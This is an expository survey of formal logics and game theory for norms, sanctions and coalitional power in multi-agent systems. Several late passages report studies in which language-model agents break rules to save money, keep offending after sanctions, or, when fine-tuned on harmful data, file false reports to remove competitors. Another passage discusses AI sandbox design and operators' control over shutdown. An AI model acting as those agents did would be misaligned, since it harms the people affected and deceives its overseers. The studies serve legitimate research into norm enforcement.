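The second way to measure robustness is to count the agents that comply or disobey. A norm's resilience is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without defeating the objective. A norm is *k*-robust if the objective is achieved exactly when at least *k* agents comply.

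| Situation | Who has to comply | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| all four agents, as above | *a* and *b*, and either *c* or *d* | 0 |
| *a* has gone home | any two of *b*, *c* and *d* | 1 |
| all four agents, each needing only a PC | any two | 2 |

The last two cases are 2-robust. The first is not *k*-robust for any *k*, because three compliant agents are enough only if they include *a* and *b*. Its resilience of 0 is a bit misleading, since either *c* or *d* could disobey without harm. Power indices can quantify such differences between agents, but a formula can describe them exactly.

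The third approach specifies which combinations of agents must comply for the objective to be achieved. In the conference example, *a* and *b* must both comply, along with at least one of *c* and *d*, and this is also sufficient. Safety engineers often reason in the same way, for example that a boiler will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2009), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge build such conditions into a logic called Norm Compliance CTL. If P is a condition on coalitions, [P]φ means that φ is true whenever the agents that comply form a coalition satisfying P, and ⟨P⟩φ means that φ is true for at least one such coalition. Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes have implemented a model checker for this logic, called NORMC.

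In this logic, compliance can be added over time but not removed. A formula can specify that *c* starts obeying after three steps, but not that *c* obeys for three steps and then stops.

### What robustness costs to check

Deleting the forbidden transitions of a coalition's members and checking the objective once is not enough to test the coalition, because obedience by more agents can make an objective fail. Suppose a designer wants it to remain possible for the westbound train to go first. The westbound train can go first if it alone obeys law L, since the eastbound train may wait, but not if both trains obey.

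Deciding whether a coalition is sufficient is therefore co-NP-complete, as Ågotnes and colleagues prove. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a larger coalition whose compliance doesn't achieve the objective. Deciding whether a coalition is necessary, or whether a norm is *k*-robust, is also co-NP-complete. But if an objective is built only from "on all paths" operators, as the two for the tunnel are, deleting further transitions cannot make a true objective false. The single test then establishes sufficiency in polynomial time.

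A designer who trusts certain agents may want to find a law that achieves its goal as long as those agents comply. This problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP and co-NP, so it is probably harder than testing a given law.

Robustness is in some tension with the preference for minimal laws. If a law contains no superfluous prohibition, every agent it constrains is necessary, because the designer could drop the prohibitions on any unnecessary agent and still achieve the objective.

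Robustness can also concern the number of violations rather than violators. Ågotnes and colleagues describe a logic by French, McCabe-Dansted and Reynolds in which a property holds "robustly" on a lawful path if it also holds on every path that departs from it by a single forbidden step and complies afterwards. Under law L, five such steps are possible from the lawful path through the tunnel. Four only cause a delay, but the fifth, in which the westbound train enters an occupied tunnel, causes a collision.

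In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues rank norms by how serious it is to break them. In their example, a patrol boat, a drone and a helicopter guard a restricted area. The drone must monitor the area, and if it does not, the helicopter must. One of the three must intercept any intruder, and if none does, one must report it. The drone must also keep its location secret, which it cannot do if it intercepts an intruder. One can then check whether the guards can always intercept or report an intruder without breaking any norm above a chosen level of severity.

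This ranking can be made without numbers. Gasparini and colleagues object to measuring severity by penalties, because if a robbery brings six months in prison and a murder 25 years, one murder would be as severe as fifty robberies. The objection is similar to the one about late deliveries and the cyclist. A ranking avoids such equivalences but leaves some pairs of violations incomparable.

### How one agent's compliance gives another power

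Deleting transitions also changes what agents can ensure. At the start of the tunnel example, the eastbound train cannot ensure that it gets through. If it enters, the westbound train may enter too, and if it waits, the westbound train may also wait, or stop inside. Once the westbound train complies with law L, the eastbound train can enter and leave, so the limit on one agent's behaviour has given another agent practical power.

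Knobbout and Dastani extend ATL to express abilities of this sort under several assumptions about who complies. These claims differ from those in Norm Compliance CTL because ATL lets the eastbound train choose a strategy. In Norm Compliance CTL, an objective about all paths must hold on every path that the remaining transitions permit, including those where the eastbound train itself makes foolish moves.

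### Norms about what others do

In all these models a norm is a list of forbidden moves. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Playing with Norms*, object that such lists cannot express norms about interaction, because under them what one agent may do never depends on what the others are doing at the same time.

For the two robots at the door, a sensible norm would be that exactly one of them goes. This makes two joint actions lawful: robot 1 goes while robot 2 waits, and the reverse. But if each robot has its own list of forbidden actions, keeping both joint actions lawful means that neither list can forbid going or waiting. It is then also lawful for both robots to go, or for both to wait. The designer can rule out a jam only by giving one robot permanent priority, rather than leaving the order open.

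Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak offer two richer kinds of norm. A collective norm forbids combinations of actions, such as "both go". An individual norm restricts each agent's actions depending on what the others do, such as "wait if the other goes, and go if the other waits". The two kinds are equally expressive if everyone complies, but not if only one robot does, because it's unclear how one robot alone can obey a ban on combinations. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak conclude that each kind needs its own definition of partial compliance.

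Norms of the second kind can also be impossible for all agents to follow at once. Suppose robot 1 must do the same as robot 2, while robot 2 must do the opposite of robot 1. Each robot has a lawful response to anything the other does, but no joint action is lawful for both. A designer of individual norms has to check for this defect, which simple lists never have.

The second complaint in *Playing with Norms* is that existing methods tend to take time exponential in the number of agents. The paper proposes a remedy for homogeneous systems, where the next state depends only on how many agents perform each action, not which ones. In a jazz trio, for example, the concert starts when one player takes the piano, one the bass and one the drums, regardless of who plays what. If ten robots each choose whether to go, this reduces 1,024 joint actions to 11 possible counts, from zero to ten.

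To exploit this, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak turn the norm into a game that rewards agents for lawful actions. At the door, a robot could get a payoff of 1 if its action is lawful given the other robot's action, and 0 if not. The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the two lawful joint actions. In homogeneous systems, algorithms can find the equilibria from the counts alone, so model checking takes time polynomial in the number of agents if the numbers of states and actions stay fixed. The norms may still treat agents differently. The result does not cover the door as modelled earlier, because there it matters which robot gets through first.

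### Norms with a memory

Lists of forbidden transitions also cannot depend on the past, unless the states record it. Suppose a patrol robot in a corridor has to inspect rooms A and B, each of which leads only back to the corridor. If the law permits the robot to enter both rooms, it may keep returning to A and never inspect B. If the law forbids it to enter one, it never inspects that room. So no set of forbidden transitions guarantees that the robot inspects both rooms, even though the task is simple.

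The rule "do not enter the room you inspected last" solves the problem. It is a dynamic norm, meaning its prohibitions change as the system runs. A designer can represent it by adding a small memory that records the last room and making the prohibitions depend on the state and the memory. Each combination of state and memory then becomes a state of a larger graph, where the dynamic norm is an ordinary set of forbidden transitions. A run-time monitor needs the same memory to recognise a violation of the rule.

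Synthesising a dynamic norm means finding its memory, the way the memory changes and the prohibitions together. If the designer limits the memory to a few values, the problem stays in NP, because an algorithm can build the larger graph for a proposed solution and check the objective there. Dynamic norms make more objectives feasible, but agents have to keep track of the past to know what is currently forbidden.

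### Changing the model itself

Two logics from 2026 have formulas that can describe changes to the model. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators to ATL for granting and revoking actions. Each update affects chosen agents in every state where a given condition is true.

In their example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three areas: a salon, a warm balcony and the room of a patient, Bob. The tank moves only when both robots go in the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 can only go left, so they have to cross the balcony to get from the salon to Bob's room. This is a problem because the tank should not get warm. Granting robot 2 the action "right" lets them reach Bob in one step. Revoking robot 1's action "left" until they are in Bob's room then ensures that they do not visit the balcony first.

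Revoking an action works like a social law. Galimullin and colleagues prove that their logic can express whether earlier kinds of social law are effective, although some kinds require first giving each state a unique label, because updates select states by formulas. Granting an action goes beyond social laws, since a prohibition could not have given robot 2 its new action. Model checking remains P-complete, as in ATL. Deciding whether some sequence of updates up to a given size achieves a goal is NP-complete.

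If a revocation would leave an agent with no action in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there. A ban that is too broad therefore has no effect there, whereas the definition of a normative system excludes such a ban.

An extension of the logic covers robots that do not know where they are. It assumes that agents always know which actions are available to them. So if robot 2 receives the action "right" only in the salon, it can tell whether it is there. The two robots can reliably choose the correct direction together only if robot 1 also knows this, so the update has to inform robot 1 too.

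In *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026), the changes happen during play. A traveller moves through a graph while a "demon" permanently removes transitions, an "angel" adds them, or both act at once. Each change has a cost, and a budget limits how much a player can spend at each step.

The demon can represent a security engineer, and the traveller a user who should not reach a server's administration module. Two transitions lead into the module. The engineer first removes whichever one the user could take next, and removes the other later. With a budget of 2, this keeps the user out permanently, unless the user is already inside. An angel can repair an error state with no exit by adding a transition back to the login page at a cost of 1, but it cannot make the user take that transition.

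Strategies of this kind are harder to verify than a fixed law because a graph can have exponentially many subgraphs. Model checking is PSPACE-complete if only the demon or only the angel can act. Catta and colleagues give an algorithm that uses exponential memory for the full logic, in which both can act.

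## When agents choose whether to comply

A robustness check shows what happens if a given agent disobeys a law, but not whether the agent would want to. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats compliance as a move in a game. Before the system starts, each agent chooses whether to comply with the law or defect, knowing that the others face the same choice.

### A law that everyone wants and nobody keeps

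Their example has two agents and a resource that only one of them can hold at a time. At each step the holder either keeps it or hands it over, and either agent may be the first holder. Each wants the resource as often and for as long as possible. A ranked list of CTL goals, numbered from 0 to 8, expresses this. These are some of agent 1's goals:

| Goal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | anything at all |
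| 4 | it always remains possible that agent 1 will get the resource |
| 6 | agent 1 gets the resource again and again, whatever happens |
| 7 | as goal 6, and agent 1 may also end up keeping it for good |
| 8 | agent 1 always has the resource |

An agent's utility is the number of its highest-ranked goal that is certain to be met, whoever starts with the resource. Without any law, both agents have a utility of 4. An agent's payoff in the game is the change in its utility from this level.

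Suppose the law forbids keeping the resource. If both agents comply, they pass it back and forth, so each reaches goal 6 and gains 2. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 can keep the resource once it gets it. Agent 2 then reaches goal 7 and gains 3, while agent 1 stays at goal 4 and gains nothing.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

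Both agents prefer universal compliance to having no law. But if agent 2 complies, agent 1 does better by defecting, and if agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets the same payoff either way. Universal compliance is therefore the only cell of the table that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Ågotnes and colleagues call a law a Nash implementation if universal compliance is an equilibrium. An algorithm can check a given law in polynomial time, because it only has to test whether any agent would gain by defecting alone, but finding a good law is harder.

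| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Would some law make every agent better off than no law? | NP-complete, even with one agent |
| Is a given law Pareto efficient, meaning that no other law is better for every agent? | co-NP-complete, even with one agent |
| Is some law that forbids at least one transition a Nash implementation? | NP-complete, even with two agents |

A law can be a Nash implementation and still leave every agent worse off. The opposite law, which forbids handing the resource over, lowers both agents' utility from 4 to 0, since neither can be sure of ever getting the resource. Yet the law is stable, because an agent that defects alone gains nothing when the other never hands the resource back. A Pareto efficient law can also be unfair. A law that makes agent 1 always hand over the resource and agent 2 always keep it is efficient, but it gives agent 1 a utility of 0 and agent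 2 a utility of 8. A designer who wants a law that agents will both accept and obey has to check that it benefits all of them and that none gains by defecting.

### How large a sanction has to be

The utilities so far are only ranks, so one cannot subtract a fine from them. Suppose instead that the payoffs in the table are in euros. A monitor catches a defector with probability *p*, and the defector then pays a fine *f*.

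If the other agent complies, complying earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − *pf* on average. Complying is at least as good if *pf* ≥ 1. In general, the detection probability times the sanction must be at least the gain from the violation. With a detection probability of 1/4, the fine has to be at least €4.

If the expected fine *pf* is between 0 and 1, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector earns 0 by complying and less than 0 by defecting. In each pure equilibrium, one agent complies and the other exploits it. If *pf* is above 1, complying is better whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to comply.

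Sanctions can be non-monetary. In *Formal Methods for Analysing, Coordinating, and Controlling Decisions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling gives the example of a household robot that vacuums at night despite a ban. The program that schedules the household's robots could give it less time at the charging station.

The condition has to hold wherever an agent can break the rule, not just on average. If a monitor catches half of all violations by day and none at night, a €4 fine deters nobody at night, even if the average detection probability is 1/4. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that AI systems trained by reward will at best comply only where the condition holds, and that compliance in a large population therefore depends on where observation is weakest.

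Mistaken sanctions also weaken deterrence. If the monitor fines compliant agents with probability *q*, complying costs *qf* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*f* ≥ gain. No fine is large enough when compliant and non-compliant agents are equally likely to be fined (*p* = *q*).

### Choosing norms and sanctions together

In a normative system game, the law is fixed and each agent chooses only whether to comply. In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani let agents choose any memoryless strategy and ask which norms and sanctions would lead self-interested agents to do what the designer wants.

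Their norms are rules about facts. One rule might be that a parked car without a ticket counts as a parking violation, and another that a parking violation leads to a fine of €50. Applying the rules adds the fine to every state where a car is parked without a ticket. Agents rank complete histories using temporal formulas, each assigned a number. Suppose a driver assigns 3 to parking without paying and never being fined, 2 to paying for parking, and 0 to everything else. Without the rules, the driver parks without paying. Once the rules apply, the driver can still do this, but the fine makes that history worth 0, so the driver pays for parking.

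The designer specifies a temporal formula as the objective for each combination of preferences the agents might have. A set of norms and sanctions implements the objective if, for every such combination, all Nash equilibria produce histories that satisfy the formula for that combination. The designer therefore needs a list of possible combinations that includes the true one, but doesn't need to know which one it is.

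A norm set passes this test if, for every strategy profile, either the resulting history meets the objective or there is an agent that would gain by switching strategies. The pattern "for every ... there is" makes verification complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems. Deciding whether a suitable norm set exists adds another "there is" at the front and is complete for Σ₃ᵖ, one level higher. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) also provides an executable language for specifying such environments.

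The definition allows only strategies without randomness, so some games have no equilibrium, for instance if one agent wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. The norm set then implements every objective, because there is no equilibrium that could violate it. A designer should check separately that an equilibrium exists.

Bulling and Dastani point out that their sanctions are unrealistically powerful, since a rule can change any fact that an agent cares about. They suggest limiting which facts the rules can change. Some agents may then care about none of the facts that the rules can still change, so no sanction will influence them.

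### When enforcement is also a choice

In the models so far, sanctions follow automatically once a monitor detects a violation. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre consider sanctions that another agent has to impose. This enforcer needs norms of its own, such as "punish violators" and "do not punish anyone else", and may break them if its payoffs favour doing so. Enforcing those norms may require a second enforcer, and so on. The regress stops only if, at some level, the designer makes violations impossible or sanctions automatic.

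Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre have suggested another solution, which is to have enforcers control each other. This works only if the enforcers do not collude. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents evolved norms for punishing those who failed to punish cheats. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who punished cheats.

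Boella and van der Torre also model the normative system as a player with beliefs, desires and goals. The system decides whether to treat an action as a violation and whether to impose the sanction. An agent that considers breaking a norm has to predict these decisions. The agent may break the norm if it expects the system to put other goals first.

A small inspection game shows why this matters. An agent gains 1 by violating a norm and pays a fine of 4 if caught. An inspection lowers the system's payoff by 1 but prevents the damage from a violation, which would otherwise lower it by 5. In each pair of payoffs, the agent's comes first.

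| | System inspects | System does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | −3, −1 | 1, −5 |

If the agent always complies, the system saves money by not inspecting, and then the agent does better by violating. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The system inspects with probability 1/4, which makes the agent indifferent, and the agent violates with probability 1/5, which makes the system indifferent. Doubling the fine to 8 halves the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate at 1/5, because that rate depends only on the system's costs.

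The threshold formula does not capture this effect because it takes the detection probability as given. It applies again if the system can commit to an inspection rate in advance. A system that credibly announces it will inspect slightly more than one time in four deters the agent completely, and its average loss is about 0.25, compared with 1 in the random equilibrium.

### Norms as signals

Some norms need no sanctions. The two robots at the door have two good equilibria and must settle on one. If a traffic light picks one robot at random to go first, neither gains by ignoring it, since either order is an equilibrium. Each robot gets 1.5 on average, compared with 0.25 in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

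The light creates a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a joint action at random and sends each agent only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating from its instruction while the others follow theirs. *Logic and Games of Norms* (Sun, 2016) builds on a proposal by Herbert Gintis and turns such devices into norms of the form "if your signal is red, give way".

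Sun's main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Driver 2 continues | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 continues | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Driver 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

Red means swerve and green means continue. The device chooses with equal probability between red for both drivers, red for driver 1 only and red for driver 2 only. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so continuing earns 5 and swerving earns 4. A driver who sees red knows that the other is equally likely to have red or green, so swerving earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average and continuing earns (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Neither driver has a reason to disobey, and each earns 10/3 on average, more than the 3 they would get by taking turns to swerve. Each driver must see only their own signal, since a driver who knew that both were red would continue.

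Sun shows that linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time, whereas finding an effective social law is NP-hard. This comparison makes correlated equilibria look slightly easier to find than they are, because the time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Linear programming can also maximise the payoff of the worst-off agent.

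Signals can solve coordination problems, but they don't remove the incentive to defect. In the resource game, an agent told to comply gains by defecting whenever there is a chance that the other agent will comply, so no correlated equilibrium includes a signal for both to comply. With signals, the agents can at best take turns being exploited, for an average payoff of 1.5 each, while a sufficient sanction gets each of them 2.

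### Fines and language models

The deterrence threshold assumes that agents weigh the expected fine against the gain. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this on twelve language models, ten of them with downloadable weights. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant told to keep costs down. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so violating the rule saved $2,400.

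| Fine | How the prompt described an audit | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | unlikely | 1 |
| $4,800 | possible | 1/2 |
| $7,200 | likely | 1/3 |

An agent that minimised expected cost would violate the rule when there was no fine or a small one, and comply when the fine was large. None of the models behaved like this. For four of them, the next table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose a certified supplier.

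| Model | Rule is a command, no fine | Rule is a command, small fine | Rule is optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |

When no fine was mentioned, ten of the twelve models always obeyed the command, although breaking it would have saved money. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine made seven models less compliant. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced a fine for doing so. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for coming late.

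The last column is harder to interpret, because choosing an uncertified supplier was not clearly a violation when the prompt called the rule optional. But that choice would still have been more expensive on average, so Gemini's 18% is not consistent with careful cost minimisation either. The models' stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations across the experiments, so they had not simply overlooked it.

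Actual punishment may have no more effect than the threat of it. In a simulated society of language-model agents, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found that one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The paper argues that this happens because a language-model agent acts on its prompt and profile, which a sanction may leave unchanged. It recommends using technical controls to block such an agent's actions and holding the organisation that runs it liable.

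Sanctions act more directly on agents that learn from reward. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation of pricing programs that use Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards it receives. The simulation included a penalty for prices above the market average, and as the penalty increased, collusion fell sharply and almost disappeared. The penalty changes the estimates that determine the agent's next action, so the result does not carry over to a language model that only reads about its fine.

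### Revising sanctions at run time

A designer who doesn't know what agents gain from a violation can guess at a suitable fine and adjust it after seeing how they respond. If the detection probability is 1/4 and an agent violates a norm when the fine is €2, its gain is probably more than €0.50. If it complies once the fine is €6, its gain is probably at most €1.50. These inferences hold only for agents that respond to the expected fine, and an agent that foresees the adjustments may comply for a while to get the fine lowered.

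Grossi and colleagues note that a sanction can be too high as well as too low, because an agent that has already incurred a very high one may have nothing left to lose from further violations. Setting the highest possible fine from the start is therefore not a good alternative.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment on adjustable sanctions. Language-model agents competed in three simulated settings: advertising on social media, running chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. They could report each other for breaking norms, and at first any report removed the accused agent permanently. Half the agents were "bad", which in one version meant they had been fine-tuned on harmful advice or insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

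The bad agents broke more norms and used false reports to get rid of competitors, though nobody had trained them to do this. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones, which is close to the case where *p* equals *q* and sanctions cannot deter. In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing hurts every agent that depends on the lake, including the bad ones.

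Ye and Steinhardt then made the system keep a reliability score for each agent, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. For the same share of bad agents removed, their best version removed half as many good agents as the original rule, though no version was best in every setting.

Escalating sanctions are sometimes unnecessary. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, included such sanctions in its simulations. No agent received even the mildest one in 500 rounds, because a reputation system had already reduced the influence of those that misbehaved. The sanctions might still deter an agent that builds up a good reputation and then abuses it, but the simulations did not test this.

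## Power: what agents can do and what rules empower them to do

Imposing a fine takes both practical and institutional power. Practical power is the ability of an agent or coalition to ensure an outcome whatever the others do. Institutional power is the capacity, conferred by rules, to create a legal or organisational fact by performing a recognised act. A parking attendant with a broken pen still has the institutional power to issue a ticket, but can't write one. An attendant who lost the job yesterday can write out a correct ticket, but the driver owes nothing because the attendant no longer has that institutional power. Knowledge matters to both kinds of power, because an agent may have a suitable action available without knowing which one it is.

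### What a coalition can force

An ATL formula describes one ability of one coalition. An effectivity function lists all such abilities for a single step. It assigns to each coalition the sets of outcomes that the coalition can force, where forcing a set means having a joint action after which the outcome lies in that set, whatever the other agents do. When the two robots are waiting at the door, these are the smallest sets:

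| Coalition | Smallest sets of next states it can force |
|---|---|
| nobody | {Start, One, Two, Jam} |
| robot 1 | {Start, Two} by waiting, {One, Jam} by going |
| robot 2 | {Start, One} by waiting, {Two, Jam} by going |
| both robots | {Start}, {One}, {Two}, {Jam} |

Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, builds coalition logic on these functions. "Coalition C can ensure φ" is true if the set of states where φ holds is one that C can force. An effectivity function is playable if it meets five conditions:

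- Outcome monotonicity: a coalition that can force a set can force every larger set containing it. Robot 1 can force {Start, Two}, so it can force {Start, One, Two}, which means avoiding a jam.
- Superadditivity: two coalitions without common members can combine what they force. Robot 1 forces {Start, Two} by waiting and robot 2 forces {Two, Jam} by going, so together they can force {Two}.
- Safety: every coalition can force the set of all outcomes.
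- Liveness: no coalition can force the empty set, since something has to happen.
- Maximality: unless it is certain that the outcome will lie outside a set, all agents together can force that set.

It follows that adding members never reduces a coalition's power, because newcomers can always contribute the set of all outcomes. It also follows that if a coalition can force an outcome, the remaining agents cannot force its opposite, because the two groups together could then force both, which is impossible.

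Superadditivity gives only a minimum for what a group can force. In an example from *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013), two people each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. Either can force "both at Bach or apart" by choosing Bach, or "both at Stravinsky or apart" by choosing Stravinsky. Combining these sets by superadditivity gives "apart" as the most precise result, but the two can also go to the same concert if they act together. By maximality, they can together force "both at Bach" because nothing rules that outcome out.

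Pauly also defines power over the whole course of a process. A coalition is partially effective for a result if it can ensure that the process, if it ends, ends only with that result. It is totally effective if it can also ensure that the process ends. If we count Both and Jam as endings, robot 1 is partially effective for Both, since it can wait until robot 2 has passed and then follow. It is not totally effective, because robot 2 may also wait forever.

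### Playable and truly playable

Every game has a playable effectivity function, but Goranko and colleagues showed that a playable function need not arise from a game when there are infinitely many outcomes. This corrects Pauly's main theorem, which stated that the playable functions are exactly the ones that arise from games. If the theorem held in full, a designer could write down who should be able to force what, check five conditions, and be sure that some assignment of actions delivers it.

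Their counterexample has one agent, and the outcomes are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent can force the outcome into any infinite set of numbers, and the empty coalition can force it into any set that leaves out only finitely many. All five conditions hold. For example, superadditivity holds because an infinite set stays infinite when it loses finitely many members. But no game has this function. In a one-agent game each action leads to a single number, so the agent could force a set with one member, whereas under this function it can force only infinite sets. The empty coalition's powers also guarantee, for every number, that it will not be the outcome, although some number must be.

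Before the players in a game act, all that is certain is that the outcome will be one that some joint action produces. The correction therefore requires a playable function to be truly playable, meaning that there is a smallest set of outcomes the empty coalition can force, and the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that contain that smallest set. In *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, Kroupa and Teheux (2014) restate the corrected theorem, under which a function comes from a game if and only if it is truly playable.

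The error matters little in practice. With finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable, so the error doesn't affect models like the door. Goranko and colleagues also prove that coalition logic cannot distinguish playable functions from truly playable ones, so its axioms remain complete.

Kroupa and Teheux measure power in degrees. Each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and a coalition's power is the highest value it can guarantee. Suppose a jam is worth 0, no movement is worth 1/2, and one robot getting through is worth 1. Then robot 1 alone has power 1/2, which it can guarantee by waiting, and the two robots together have power 1.

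### Four positions towards a fact

An agent that cannot force an outcome may still be able to prevent it, and simply calling the agent "unable" does not tell us whether it can. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, therefore asks both whether a coalition can make a fact true and whether it can make the fact false.

| Can force it | Can force its opposite | Wang's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control | an agent whose action alone decides the matter |
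| yes | no | positive determination | one of several monitors, each able to trigger an emergency shutdown |
| no | yes | adverse determination | a board member, when a motion needs everyone's consent |
| no | no | full inability | a player who wants two coins to match but chooses only one of them |

Robot 1 at the door has adverse determination over a jam, since it can prevent one but not cause one alone. It has full inability over whether exactly one robot gets through on this step, because whether it waits or goes, robot 2 can still settle the matter either way. Together, the two robots have full control over both matters. An agent with full inability can thus still be indispensable to a coalition, and measuring how often that happens requires numerical indices.

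If a coalition has full control over a fact, the remaining agents are fully unable to determine it, because they can't force the opposite of anything the coalition can force. The converse doesn't always hold. For example, each robot is fully unable to determine whether exactly one gets through, but neither has full control over it. The converse does hold in games where, for every coalition and outcome, either the coalition can force the outcome or the other agents can prevent it.

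Wang also proves a result that reduces the work of verification. If an agent can determine neither whether a price exceeds 80 nor whether it exceeds 100, then it cannot determine whether the price exceeds 90. An agent that could force the price above 90 could force it above 80, and one that could keep it at or below 90 could keep it at or below 100. When an agent can determine neither end of a range, the thresholds in between therefore don't need to be checked separately.

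Wang's proposed use for sandboxing AI systems is more doubtful. Wang suggests that a sandbox should leave the system fully unable to determine whether a breach occurs, since a system that can guarantee the absence of a breach might use this as leverage. Taken literally, this test rejects a sandbox that makes breaches impossible, because even the empty coalition, and therefore the AI system, can then guarantee that none occurs. The test makes more sense for matters that somebody else should decide, such as whether the operators switch the system off. In that case, requiring that the operators have full control is enough, because the system's full inability follows. Full inability also doesn't rule out an action that causes a breach 99 times out of 100, since such an action does not guarantee either outcome.

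### When agents get in each other's way

All of this assumes that agents choose independently, so that any action available to one agent can be combined with any action available to another. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two agents are in a room with one chair. Each can sit down, but they can't both sit at once.

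Suppose there is only one chair, and agents *a* and *b* each have an action after which they are certain to be sitting. Superadditivity must be dropped, because it would let them force both to be sitting at once, which is impossible. The link between control and inability also fails, since *a* has full control over whether *a* sits, yet *b* can force *a* not to sit by taking the chair. "Can ensure" now makes the weaker claim that the agent has an action that settles the matter if the agent manages to carry it out, which another agent may prevent by acting first.

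Standard game models make two further assumptions that can fail. One is that every agent always has an available action, which is false once a game of rock-paper-scissors is over. The other is that each joint action has exactly one result, which is false when the floor at the door is slippery. Keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions gives eight classes of models.

For two agents, Chen and colleagues characterise the possible powers in all eight classes. A second paper, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026), extends this to any finite number of agents in the four classes that do not assume independence. The remaining conditions include liveness and the rule that larger coalitions have at least as much power. This rule must now be an axiom because it no longer follows from superadditivity.

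Both papers also treat a finer notion of power, because effectivity functions lose information. Suppose robot *a* controls a warehouse gate and can open it, close it, or leave the decision to robot *b*. If delegation breaks, so that the gate closes whenever *a* delegates, robot *b* no longer has any say. The effectivity function nevertheless stays the same for every coalition. Robot *a* can still force "open" and "closed", and therefore also "open or closed", because monotonicity adds every superset.

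An actual power is the exact set of outcomes that an action leaves possible. "Open or closed" is an actual power of robot *a* only when delegation works. Using actual powers, a designer can require an agent to achieve its own goal while leaving others able to achieve theirs, which a list of guarantees cannot express.

Actual powers are harder to characterise. With three agents, what agents 1 and 2 can do together and what agents 2 and 3 can do together must both result from the same actions of agent 2. Conditions that only compare a coalition with a larger one containing it do not ensure this, and Chen and colleagues give a three-agent example that meets all of them but does not come from any game. The sequel adds a condition on how the powers of different coalitions fit together, which is enough to characterise actual powers in the four classes without independence. When independence is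 assumed, the natural extension of that condition is not enough. There is a characterisation for all eight classes, but it uses abstract labels in place of joint actions, so it explains less about power itself.

### Knowing how

A thief has one attempt to open a safe with a three-digit combination before it locks for good. One of the 1,000 possible numbers will open the safe, so by the definition of practical power the thief can ensure that it opens. The thief knows this but does not know which number is correct, so the chance of success is one in a thousand.

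The definition goes wrong because it looks for a successful action in each state separately, and the thief cannot tell the 1,000 possible states apart. Two claims need separating:

- The thief knows that the safe can be opened: for every state the thief considers possible, some action opens the safe there.
- The thief knows how to open it: some action opens the safe in every state the thief considers possible.

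If K means "the thief knows that", the formula K⟨⟨thief⟩⟩○*open* expresses only the weaker claim that the thief knows some action will make *open* true, not which action. To capture know-how, logicians restrict agents to uniform strategies, which choose the same action in states the agent cannot distinguish. They then require one such strategy to succeed in all the states the agent considers possible. This is one reason model checking is harder when agents see only some of the facts. A single action has to work in all states that look alike, so the algorithm can no longer label states one at a time.

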